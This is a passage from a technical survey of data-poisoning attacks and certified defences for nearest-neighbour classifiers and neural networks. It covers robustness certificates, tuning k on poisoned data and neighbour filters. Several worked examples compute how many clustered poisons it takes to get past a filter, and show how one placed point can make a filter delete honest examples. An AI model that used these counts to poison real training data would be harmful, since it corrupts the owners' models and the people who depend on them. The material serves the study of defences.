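On both datasets, kNN also did better than the two rival methods, and rNN did better than kNN at large budgets. Jia and colleagues repeated the tests for backdoor attacks by adding a white square to the corner of each test image, and the certified accuracies hardly changed.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

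All these certificates for kNN and rNN assume that k or r, the distance measure and the feature extractor are fixed and clean, so they do not cover the attacks on tuning, scaling and encoders described earlier. Histograms of oriented gradients meet this condition because a fixed formula computes them from each image separately. Jia and colleagues avoided pretrained extractors in their main experiments because an attacker might have poisoned them. When they used CLIP features, they assumed CLIP was clean.

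The certificate also applies when the stored examples are already poisoned, because turning the poisoned training set back into the clean one takes as many changes as poisoning it did. If a prediction made with the current data has a safe budget of ten, and at most ten stored examples are poisons, the clean data would have produced the same label. The owner needs to know only an upper limit on the number of poisons, not which examples they are.

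### Later ensemble defences

Bagging predictions can now be certified jointly, as rNN predictions can. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use integer programming to calculate the largest number of bagging predictions that one poisoned training set can change at once. They also choose each classifier's training sample with a hash function instead of at random, which limits how many classifiers each training example can affect. rNN would probably have a smaller lead over this version of bagging.

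Two other papers improve on Deep Partition Aggregation. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and uses each part to train several classifiers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading labels. It certifies the result by calculating how many poisoned points it would take for one label to overtake the winner, and how many for two labels to both overtake it, which would keep it out of the second round.

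There may be little room for major improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If so, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. A constant factor still matters in practice, and the differences on MNIST could easily fall within one.

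### Few examples per class

Counting votes gives weak guarantees when there are only five or ten examples of each class. With five per class, a target has at most five neighbours with the right label, and a unanimous vote of five is safe against only two poisoned points.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses the distances as well. For each class, its classifier measures the target's distance from every example, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average.

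Suppose the As lie 4, 5, 6, 13 and 14 units from the target and the Bs 3, 11, 12, 30 and 31. For every odd k from 3 to 9, A wins by a single vote, so the vote gap gives no guarantee against even one poison. FCert drops the nearest and farthest example of each class and averages the remaining distances, which gives 8 for A and 17.7 for B. One poison can raise A's average to at most 11 or lower B's to no less than 8.7. A's average remains smaller in both cases, so one poison cannot change the prediction. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the pretrained encoders CLIP and DINOv2, FCert gave stronger guarantees than bagging, Deep Partition Aggregation and kNN.

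Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, also use the distance between the target and a text such as "a photo of a dog". An attacker who tampers only with the examples cannot change this distance. With ten images for each of five classes, their classifier was 98% accurate without an attack, compared with 88% for FCert and 80% for kNN. On a harder set of images with three poisons, its certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. On the first set with four poisons, a version that certifies test inputs jointly reached 94%, compared with 37% for FCert, though part of that difference comes from certifying the inputs jointly. These classifiers compare whole classes instead of taking a vote among neighbours, so their guarantees do not apply to kNN.

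### Exact certificates against false labels

Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation both assume that one poisoned point in a classifier's training data is enough to change its vote, which can be far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker must flip in each part of the data to change the vote of the classifier trained on it, and use these counts to find the fewest flips that would overturn the majority.

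If ten networks vote eight to two and the winner also wins ties, an attacker has to change four votes to change the prediction. The prediction is therefore safe against three flipped labels if each vote takes one flipped label to change, and against 159 if each vote takes 40.

The method relies on a mathematical property of very wide neural networks. With strong enough regularisation, which limits the effect of individual examples, such a network chooses between two classes by the sign of

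Σ y_i Q(t, i),

where the sum runs over all the training examples, y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the label of example i, and Q(t, i) is the similarity between that example and the target t, as determined by the network's design. This is close to a distance-weighted vote in which the whole training set takes part. Flipping a label reverses a vote without changing any weights, so the attacker does best to flip the heaviest votes for the winner first. Counting flips until the sign changes gives the exact number. The same count would work for relabelling attacks on a distance-weighted kNN with two labels.

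The results cast doubt on the value of splitting the data into many parts.

| Label flips that the median correct prediction withstands | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) |

Levine and Feizi reported higher figures for a version of Deep Partition Aggregation designed for false labels. Using different classifiers, they reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. Their medians also covered the whole test set, including images that the ensemble got wrong. The exact method does better when the attacker can flip many labels. A single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while an ensemble of 1,000 parts cannot guarantee anything beyond 500 flips.

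The earlier *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) handled only a few hundred labelled examples, but its method could also certify many test inputs against a single set of false labels. Both methods are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and neither covers inserted or deleted examples. The kNN certificate also covers insertions and deletions and does not need the infinite-width approximation, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not include kNN in their comparisons.

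Splitting the data also works badly when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that dividing the labels of a citation network of scientific papers into 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%, although they regard splitting as the most effective approach for images. They recovered much of the loss by letting each classifier guess extra labels for its own training. A kNN avoids this problem because it keeps all its labels in one collection.

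Another recent approach limits the influence of each example during training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates for neural networks from the random noise that privacy-preserving training adds for this purpose. These certificates can cover an attacker who changes both the training set and the test input. A kNN vote count holds only for the exact input that the owner tested, so the backdoor results of Jia and colleagues apply only to their white square trigger.

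## Proving or refuting robustness when k is tuned on poisoned data

The vote-counting certificate treats k as fixed, but an owner may have tuned k on the same data that the attacker corrupted. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) include the tuning in the proof. They start from a training set that may already contain up to n inserted poisoned points and ask whether the target would have received a different label without those points.

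### All the clean sets the data could have come from

Suppose the owner of a training set T believes that at most n of its examples are poisons but cannot tell which. If the attacker only inserted examples, the clean data are T without the poisons, so they must be one of the sets in

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n},

where |T \ T′| is the number of examples removed from T. A prediction is n-poisoning robust if the owner would get the same label from every one of these sets after tuning k on it. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni introduced this definition in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2020), for models that classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.

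If a prediction is proven robust, the owner can use it even if T contains poisoned examples. If some possible clean set gives a different label, the prediction is not robust, and Li and colleagues recommend that the owner discard it. Finding such a set is not evidence of tampering, and the examples missing from it may be genuine. A robust prediction can also be wrong, because the definition of robustness doesn't involve the target's true label.

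The answer can differ greatly from what a future attacker could achieve. Suppose that k is always 7, the hundred examples nearest the target are all As, and all the others are Bs. Four new Bs placed at the target would change the prediction. But if at most 96 of the existing examples are poisoned, removing them would not change the label, because at least four of the hundred As would remain and win by at least four votes to three. The definition also covers less than a general certificate would, because the clean set is not in Δₙ(T) if the attacker relabelled or deleted examples.

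With four training examples and n = 2, there are four ways to remove one example and six ways to remove two, which makes ten possible clean sets besides T itself. The number grows very quickly.

| Training examples | n | Possible clean sets, not counting T |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 13 | 2 | 91 |
| 135 | 2 | 9,180 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 3 × 10²³ |
| 60,000 | 180 | about 4 × 10⁵³⁰ |

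Trying them all means tuning k again for each one. On Iris, a collection of flower measurements with 135 training examples, this took an average of 51 minutes per test input with n = 2.

### A quick check that skips the tuning

Li and colleagues' method first runs a check that treats every candidate k as if tuning might choose it. For each candidate, it takes the k + n nearest examples, removes n with the winning label, and repeats the vote. The prediction is robust if the winning label is the same for all candidates and still wins after each removal.

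The ten labels used earlier were A A B A A B A B A B, and k is fixed at 7 here. For n = 2, the nine nearest examples include six As and three Bs. Removing two As leaves A ahead by four to three, so the prediction passes. For n = 3, the ten nearest examples include six As and four Bs. Removing three As leaves B ahead by four to three, so the prediction fails.

For a fixed k, the check is exact because no other n deletions weaken the winning label more. The greedy deletion search of Su and colleagues is exact for the same reason. When the check fails, it also gives a counterexample, which here is the training set without its three nearest As.

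Robustness is harder to judge when k is tuned. Suppose the owner chooses k from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and n = 2. With the current data, A wins for all four values of k.

| Candidate k | Labels of the k + 2 nearest | Votes for A and B after removing two As | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A B | 0–1 | B |
| 3 | A A B A A | 2–1 | A |
| 5 | A A B A A B A | 3–2 | A |
| 7 | A A B A A B A B A | 4–3 | A |

The check fails at k = 1, but this does not refute the prediction's robustness. The label becomes B only if the clean set lacks the two nearest As and tuning on that set picks k = 1. Whether tuning picks k = 1 depends on the rest of the training data.

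When 1 is among the candidate values of k, the check passes only if the n + 1 nearest examples all have the same label. Li and colleagues used candidates from 1 to a tenth of the size of the training set in their experiments. On MNIST with n = 180, the 181 nearest examples therefore had to share a label, and 75% of the test images still passed. The check usually takes less than a second.

### Searching for a counterexample

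For a target that fails the quick check, the method looks for a possible clean set that gives another label. For each candidate k, it first finds the fewest neighbours whose removal would change the vote. It can use binary search because if m removals are enough, m + 1 are too, since also removing the nearest non-voting example leaves the same k voters. With k = 7 and n = 3, the search on the ten labels tries two removals, after which A still wins, then three, after which B wins, and stops. For n = 180, it needs at most eight trials instead of up to 180.

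If the minimum number of removals for some k exceeds n, no clean set can change the label at that k, so the method drops that k. For any other k, a counterexample must remove at least that minimum number from the k + n nearest examples. In the case with four candidate values of k, only k = 1 remains, and a counterexample must remove two of the three nearest examples, which leaves three sets to try. Without this step, there would be 500,500 sets to try for a training set of 1,000 examples.

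The method then tunes k on each remaining set and classifies the target again. Of the three sets in the example, only the one without the As at 1 cm and 2 cm has a B as the target's nearest neighbour. If tuning on that set picks k = 1, the method has refuted the prediction's robustness for n = 2. Otherwise, it has proved the prediction robust. Larger problems can leave too many sets to check, so Li and colleagues stop the search after 30 minutes per input and label unfinished cases unknown.

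The shortcut fails if some candidate k already gives a different label on the present data. The required number of removed neighbours is then zero, and removing examples anywhere in the feature space might make tuning select that k. Li and colleagues state that this never happened in their experiments. If this is literally true, every counterexample in those tests had to remove some examples near the target, so a change in k alone could not have changed any prediction. That is surprising given the thousands of candidate values on the larger datasets, but it fits the earlier suspicion that poisoning k is a clumsy way to attack a chosen target.

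### Reusing the cross-validation

On MNIST, choosing k by cross-validation can take 30 minutes, while classifying one input takes less than a minute. Li and colleagues therefore run full cross-validation only once, on T, and store the examples that each candidate k misclassifies.

For each possible clean set, the method takes the removed examples off these lists and repeats only the predictions that might have changed. These are the predictions for examples that fail the quick check and had at least one removed example among their nearest neighbours, counting out to the largest candidate k. The quick check probably saves more work than the neighbour test, because the largest k is a tenth of the training set and each removed example is therefore a neighbour of roughly a tenth of the others.

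This shortcut keeps every example in its original cross-validation group. An owner who had started from the clean set might have divided it differently and chosen another k. The quick check's proofs would still hold because they apply to every candidate k, but the search's results hold only for one division of the data.

### Results on six datasets

Li and colleagues built each training set by inserting a random number of poisons, up to n, into an ordinary dataset. They made the poisons by randomly altering the features and labels of existing examples, without trying to change particular predictions.

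The Iris dataset is small enough to allow a comparison between the new method and full enumeration. With n = 2, enumeration found that 14 of the 15 test predictions were robust and one was not. The new method gave the same results in an average of five seconds per input. With n = 3, enumeration hit its two-hour limit on 14 of the 15 inputs, while the new method proved 13 predictions robust, refuted robustness for one and left one undecided.

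Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets are Digits (a smaller set of handwritten digits), HAR (phone sensor readings of people's movements) and Letter (letters of the alphabet).

| Dataset | n | n as a share of an average class | Proved robust | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 7% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 16 | 10% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| HAR | 97 | 6% | 71.8% | 26.8% | about 1% |
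| Letter | 190 | 26% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0% |
| MNIST | 180 | 3% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 3% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% |

On Letter, 190 examples are only 1% of the training set, but each of the 26 classes has only about 730 examples, so the owner is allowing for the possibility that a quarter of the examples of one letter are poisons. Few targets have enough neighbours of the right letter for their predictions to withstand that many. On CIFAR-10, n is only 3% of each class, as on MNIST. The difference between the results on those two datasets probably comes from their features, because photographs of different things are often close together in feature space, while different handwritten digits seldom are.

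An owner who discarded every prediction not proved robust would keep three quarters of the predictions on MNIST, about a third on CIFAR-10 and almost none on Letter. A smaller n helps a good deal. With n = 1 on MNIST, the quick check alone proved 90% of the predictions robust, and the search refuted none of the other 10%.

In return, the owner can rely on the method not to prove a prediction robust if at most n inserted poisons have changed the target's label. This is because the real clean set is one of the possible clean sets, and it gives the old label. The guarantee holds wherever the attacker placed the poisons, subject to the caveat about cross-validation groups.

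The method is slow, averaging 47 seconds per input on MNIST and 558 seconds on CIFAR-10. At the CIFAR-10 rate, checking 10,000 images on one processor core would take about 65 days.

### Why counting votes decides fewer cases

Li and colleagues also ran their own 2022 method and the vote-counting certificate of Jia and colleagues on the same data. The table gives the share of test inputs that each method left undecided for the values of n above.

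| Dataset | Vote counting | 2022 method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 100% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| HAR | 100% | 28.3% | 0.8% |
| Letter | 100% | 94.5% | 0% |
| MNIST | 38.1% | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 64.0% | 0% |

Vote counting can never show that a prediction is not robust, so every non-robust target stays undecided. It also proves less, because it assumes the worst case for every poison. It certifies the ten-label example against only one poison, whereas the quick check proved it safe for n = 2. The difference grows with n, because a larger n requires a larger vote gap, and the gap cannot exceed k. On Digits, vote counting certified 170 of 180 predictions for n = 1 but none for n = 16, where it needs a gap of at least 32. The quick check has no such limit, because it also uses examples beyond the k nearest, which would replace any voters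 that were poisons.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jia and colleagues, whose certificate also covers relabelling, deletion and future attacks. But the certificate leaves out the tuning of k, so Li and colleagues regard it as unsound for their problem.

The 2022 method can only prove robustness. It proved 75.0% of the predictions robust on MNIST and 36.0% on CIFAR-10, the same shares as the 2023 method, and slightly more on Digits (80.6% against 80.0%). Except on Iris, almost all of the 2023 method's improvement therefore comes from refutations. Most of the predictions that the older method could not prove robust were not robust, so an owner who only wants to know which predictions to keep loses little by using the older and much faster method.

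### Wrong labels instead of inserted examples

In *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, the same three researchers (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) study data in which up to n labels are wrong. Their motivation is historical prejudice, such as past decisions that systematically mislabelled members of a minority, but their proof covers any n false labels, including an attacker's. The possible clean sets now contain the same examples as T, with up to n labels changed.

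For a fixed k, they require the vote gap to exceed 2n, which is the guarantee of Jia and colleagues with ties going against the winner. The new part is the treatment of tuning. For each k, the method calculates the lowest and highest cross-validation error that n wrong labels could produce. Suppose the ranges for four values of k are 10–20%, 10–30%, 30–40% and 30–50%. The first has an error of at most 20%, so tuning can never choose either of the last two, whose errors are at least 30%. The vote gap therefore has to be wide enough only for the first two.

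The error bounds are cautious in one respect, because they allow a different set of n wrong labels for each example tested. But they seem slightly too optimistic in another, because the algorithm as printed varies the labels of an example's neighbours but not the example's own label, which could also be wrong. The number of mistakes might then fall outside the calculated range by up to n, and the method could rule out a k that tuning would have chosen.

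| Dataset | Training examples | Wrong labels allowed | Predictions proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Student | 649 | 1 | 60.0% |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Default (loans) | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% |

Enumeration on the two smallest datasets found that 50.0% of Salary predictions and 70.8% of Student predictions were truly robust, so the method missed some. The method took at most 2.3 seconds per input on average. It can also require that the label stay the same when the person's recorded gender changes and their other numerical features shift by up to 1% of their range. Under all these conditions, the share of Adult predictions it proves robust drops from 76.2% to 43.6%.

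### Related work on exact answers

Database researchers had asked a similar question about accidental errors. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) considers training data with missing values, where each way of filling the gaps gives a different classifier. It calls a prediction certain if all these classifiers agree. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, an algorithm can check this in linear or polynomial time, even though the number of possible datasets is exponential. It can also count how many of these datasets lead to each label. *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Fan and Koutris, 2022) studies data that break consistency rules, for example by listing one postcode under two cities. Depending on the rules, checking whether every repair of the data gives the same label either takes polynomial time or is coNP-hard, so no known method solves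 all large cases quickly.

No later method seems to decide n-poisoning robustness for a kNN with a tuned k, and recent exact methods address other threats or models. Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, give exact answers for kNN when an attacker alters the input at prediction time but not the training data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) addresses poisoned training data, but for small neural networks.

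## Filtering or relabelling points that disagree with their neighbours

A certificate identifies predictions that an attack cannot change, but it leaves the poisoned points in the training set. A neighbour filter is meant to eliminate them before the classifier makes any predictions. It deletes or relabels any training example whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This works well on a false label surrounded by correct ones, but much less well on a group of poisoned points with the same false label, because they are one another's neighbours and their labels match.

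### Wilson's editing rule

The classic version comes from Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, who wanted better accuracy and had no attacker in mind. His rule has three steps:

1. For each training example, find the K nearest other examples and their most common label, breaking ties at random.
2. After checking all the examples, delete every one whose label differs from its neighbours' most common label.
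3. Give each new input the label of the single nearest example that remains.

Wilson favoured K = 3, which deletes an example if at least two of its three nearest neighbours have the other label. Suppose that, in some part of the feature space, 90% of a very large training set is A and 10% is B. The best possible classifier always predicts A there and is wrong 10% of the time. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong 18% of the time, because it copies the label of the closest example. Editing deletes 2.8% of the As and 97.2% of the Bs. The remaining examples are 99.7% As, and the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier's error falls to 10.3%. A vote among three neighbours without editing would be wrong 12.2% of the time.

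Wilson calculated that, with unlimited data, the error after editing with K = 3 is at most 14.9% above the lowest achievable error. With K = 20 the figure is 6.6%, which he thought too small an improvement to justify the extra work. But his analysis assumes that all the training examples come independently from the same distributions as the inputs, which isn't true when an attacker chooses where to place some of them.

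### Relabelling instead of deleting

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) relabels suspicious training examples instead of deleting them. For each training example, the algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours and the share that have the most common label among them. If that share is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, the example gets that label. With k = 7 and η = 0.8, at least six neighbours must agree before a label changes. With two labels and η = 0.5, the threshold is always met, so every example takes its neighbours' majority label. The defender can repeat the procedure until no more labels change.

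The defence was tested against an attacker who flips labels to damage a linear classifier. The attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that causes the most errors on a separate set of examples, then repeats the search for the next flip. Each training set had 100 examples, so flipping 20% of the labels meant 20 flips.

| Dataset | Increase in error after 20% flips, no defence | Error after relabelling |
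|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 2.8 times | Similar to clean data |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 6.0 times | Very slightly above clean data |
| Spam emails | 4.5 times | Similar to clean data |

The algorithm also relabels some honest examples, so the error was slightly higher when there was no attack. With a higher η, it relabels fewer examples and so gives less protection. A larger k helped when there were many poisoned examples but was slightly harmful when there were few.

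Two features of the experiment favour the defence. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not alter, as many as the training set contained. The attack is also easier to filter, because the label flips that tilt a linear boundary most tend to lie far from it, deep inside the other class, where few neighbours share the false label. An attacker targeting a kNN classifier would flip labels close together around the target.

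### Deep k-NN

Peri and colleagues designed their filter, Deep k-NN, against the clean-label poisons described earlier. The filter measures distances between the features that a neural network computes in its last layer before the output. It deletes a training example if another label is more common among the example's k nearest neighbours. The owner then trains or fine-tunes the network on the remaining examples.

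Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with poison sets that had all succeeded against an undefended network. The feature-collision attack used 16 sets of 50 poisons. The convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons, used 102 sets of 5 in a fine-tuning set of about 500 images.

| Attack on a neural network | k | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
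|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |

Deleting images at random was less effective. Removing 10% of them stopped 12.5% of the feature-collision attacks and 33.2% of the convex polytope attacks.

These are excellent results, but the filters used far more neighbours than there were poisons. Each poison had at most 49 other poisons among its 5,000 neighbours in one test, and at most four among 50 in the other. Peri and colleagues recommend making k more than twice the number of poisons, so that poisons can never be a majority in any neighbourhood, but the attacker also influences how many poisons there are.

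### Five poisons instead of four

None of these experiments measures what a filter adds to a kNN classifier, but we can work it out by counting. Suppose k = 7 and all the clean points near the target are labelled A. Without a filter, four near-identical points labelled B, placed at the target, win the vote four to three.

Now suppose the owner first applies a filter that also uses seven neighbours. Each of the four poisons has the other three as its nearest neighbours, followed by four points labelled A. The majority label is therefore A, so the filter deletes all four poisons and the target keeps its label. With five poisons, each has four neighbours labelled B and three labelled A, so all five pass the filter. The target's neighbours then vote five to two for B, and its label changes. The filter has raised the number of poisons needed from four to five.

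The reason is that a poison placed on the target has the same neighbours as the target, except that it cannot vote for itself. For a filter with an odd size f, each of m clustered poisons sees m − 1 Bs and f − m + 1 As. The poisons pass if m − 1 is more than half of f, so the smallest cluster that passes has

m = (f + 3)/2

members.

| Filter size f | Smallest cluster of poisons that passes | Poisons needed to win a vote of k = 7 |
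|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 51 | 27 | 27 |

A filter that checks fewer than k neighbours adds nothing against this attack, since any cluster large enough to win the vote also passes the filter. Against a larger filter, which checks f neighbours, the attacker needs as many poisons as against an unfiltered vote among f + 2 neighbours. Wilson's rule, with three neighbours for editing and one for the prediction, takes three poisons to defeat, the same as a plain kNN with k = 5.

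Honest Bs near the target help the poisons pass the filter as well as win the vote. The ten labels used earlier were A A B A A B A B A B, and without a filter the attacker needed three insertions. Three poisons at the target fail a seven-neighbour filter, because the seven nearest neighbours of each are two other poisons, one honest B and four As. Four poisons pass, so the filter again raises the number of insertions needed by at most one.

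The formula also shows that the attacks on Deep k-NN were far from succeeding. Because that filter keeps tied labels, a cluster would need 2,501 members to pass at k = 5,000, where the attackers used 50, and 26 at k = 50, where they used five.

### Why scattered mistakes are easier to find

The same filter is very effective against random mistakes. If each label near the target has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong label passes a seven-neighbour filter only when at least four of its neighbours are wrong too. By the earlier calculation, this happens 0.27% of the time. A filter could therefore remove hundreds of random mistakes from a large training set and still let through five chosen by an attacker.

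Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, prove a guarantee that makes this dependence explicit. They allow any pattern of false labels, and define S as the smallest distance between two corrupted examples. Away from class boundaries, and with high probability, the filter flags exactly the examples whose labels are not the most likely ones, provided that k is at least a constant times log n and at most a constant times

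S^D × n,

where n is the number of clean examples and D the number of features. (Both constants also depend on the data and on how clear the true labels are.) If the corrupted examples move to half their former spacing, the largest permitted k shrinks by a factor of 4 with two features and 1,024 with ten. For poisons placed almost on top of one another, no k satisfies both conditions, and the theorem promises nothing.

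Bahri and colleagues illustrate this with a kNN classifier with k = 10 and two classes in the plane. They place 100 examples with flipped labels on a square grid and add 100 clean ones. As the grid gets tighter, accuracy falls and the classifier needs more clean examples to make up for it. In their main experiments, they use the filter to protect neural networks against random label errors, and it matches or outperforms many methods that are more elaborate.

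Concentrated errors can be accidental. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. In one of the paper's tests, a neural network trained on handwritten digits was still almost 100% accurate when 20% of the labels were changed at random, but only about 80% accurate when the same share of false labels was concentrated in a few groups. The paper uses kNN to explain the difference. When errors are concentrated, nearly every neighbourhood is either wholly clean or wholly corrupted, so the share of wrong predictions is roughly the share of wrong labels. A filter that looks for disagreement between neighbours would also miss these errors, because a poodle's neighbours are other poodles with the same false label.

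### Tests with more poisons

*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes an attack that places the target at the centre of a group of poisons in feature space, and tests it against the Deep k-NN defence. The victims were neural networks the attacker had not seen, fine-tuned on 50 images per class. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Neighbours used by the filter | 5 poisons | 10 poisons |
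|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 14 | 0% | 15.3% |
| 18 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of poisons roughly doubled the size of the filter needed to stop them. By the counting argument, a filter must check at least 2m − 1 neighbours to be sure of removing a cluster of m poisons, which is 9 for five poisons and 19 for ten. The attack stopped working at about those sizes. Smaller filters also caught many poisons, presumably because the poisons surrounded the target at some distance instead of being packed tightly together.

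With ten poisons and k = 22, the filter removed about 31 images. Roughly 21 of these were clean, a moderate loss of 4% of the fine-tuning set. Filters of this kind don't help much when poisons outnumber the clean examples of the target's class, and in that case most of the poisons passed. The filter was also weaker for targets that belonged to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a flower in a set of vehicles and animals, because no class of clean examples then surrounds the poisons and votes against them. With k = 50, 66% of such attacks still succeeded. Stopping them all required k above 150 and removed about 45 clean images.

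*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) used more poisons. Its fine-tuning sets again had 50 images per class, but poisons made up 14% of the data, or about 70 images, which is more than the target's whole class. The results cover only attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

| Attack on a neural network | Success against Deep k-NN, average of four networks |
|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8% |
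| Bullseye polytope | 66% |
| Gradient matching | 48% |

The averages combine widely different results from individual networks, with bullseye polytope succeeding 99% of the time on one and 30% on another. The paper's own defence compares each example's features with the average features of each class, at several depths of the network, and deletes the example if the closest class does not match its label. This cut the average attack success rate to under 4%, because adding more poisons beside the target does not move the average of the target's class.

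Gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew* (2020), can avoid a filter in another way. It alters training images so that learning from them pushes the network's weights in the direction that mislabels the target. When the victim trains the whole network from scratch, these poisons lie among clean images of their own class, so their neighbours have the same label. This is a serious weakness if the filter protects a neural network. It matters less for a kNN on fixed features, because a poison that stays among its own class is not a neighbour of the target and has no vote on the target's label.

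None of these tests used an attacker who planned for the filter. *Bullseye Polytope* mentions that an attacker could adapt by adding poisons close to the existing ones, but assumes that the attacker does not know about the defence. For a kNN, the counting argument already describes this attack, which requires the target's features, an upper limit on the size of the filter and enough copies.

### How a filter can delete honest examples

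An attacker can also poison the filter's votes. Suppose that clean points labelled A lie at every whole centimetre along a line, on both sides of a target at 0, and that the attacker puts five points labelled B at the target. A seven-neighbour filter keeps the Bs but deletes the four As within 2 cm of the target, because each of these As has at least four Bs among its seven nearest neighbours. The As at 3 cm have at most three Bs among theirs, so the filter keeps them.

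These deletions extend the damage to other inputs. A kNN with k = 7 gives the label B to any input within 2 cm of the poisons before filtering, and to any input within 3 cm afterwards. Relabelling extends the distance equally, because it turns the four clean As into Bs. Repeating either procedure also deletes or relabels the As at 3 cm.

Four poisoned points would also make the filter remove those four clean As, even though it removes the poisoned points too. All the rules described so far check every example against the original training set, so a poisoned point still votes on its neighbours before the filter deletes it. Losing the clean As hardly matters in a region full of As, since more lie just beyond them, but it can change a prediction near a class boundary.

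Suppose Wilson's rule uses three neighbours and the target is at 0 on a line. Clean training points labelled A lie at 1, 3 and 5 cm, and clean points labelled B lie at −2, −4 and −5 cm. All six pass the filter, and the target's nearest example is the A at 1 cm, so the prediction is A. The attacker then adds one point labelled B at 1.5 cm.

| Example | Labels of its three nearest neighbours | Result |
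|---|---|---|
| A at 1 cm, before the attack | A, B, A | Kept |
| A at 1 cm, after the attack | B, A, B | Deleted |
| Poison at 1.5 cm | A, A, then a tie between A and B | Deleted |

The filter keeps the other five examples. The target's nearest remaining example is now the B at −2 cm, so the prediction changes to B. Inspecting the filtered training set would not reveal a poison. Without the filter, the same poison would not have changed the prediction, because the A at 1 cm was closer to the target.

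The vote-counting certificate of Jia and colleagues does not cover a kNN classifier that uses a neighbour filter. Its proof relies on each inserted example replacing at most one vote. If several of a target's voters pass the filter by narrow margins, one well-placed poisoned point could cause the filter to remove them all. An owner who wants a guarantee has to either include the filter in the proof or stop using the filter.

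### Large filters and small classes

A filter that uses more neighbours forces the attacker to add more poisons, but it also deletes more honest examples. The vote treats m poisons in the middle of another class the same as m honest examples in the same position, so a filter with 2m − 1 neighbours deletes either group.

In the mapping tutorial mentioned earlier, an analyst marks about ten points as mangroves. A filter that compares each point with its 19 nearest neighbours would delete all ten if their other neighbours shared one label. For the cell-annotation software, removing a cluster of 251 falsely labelled cells would require a filter of about 501 neighbours. Biologists are often looking for rare cell types, and the same filter could delete a genuine one with up to 251 reference cells if those cells resembled a more common type closely enough to lie among its cells.

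The filter also deletes clean examples near class boundaries. Wilson intended this because it sharpens the boundary, but it makes deletion weak evidence that a point is poisoned. In the test with ten *Bullseye Polytope* poisons, only about a third of the deleted images were poisons.

Peri and colleagues studied the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class. They recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. The network's accuracy fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times. This advice depends on having many classes. When k is twice the class size, a clean image still has 49 neighbours from its own class, and the rest are divided among nine other classes. With only two classes of 50 and a k of 99, every example would have 49 neighbours from its own class and 50 from the other, so the filter would delete the entire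 training set.

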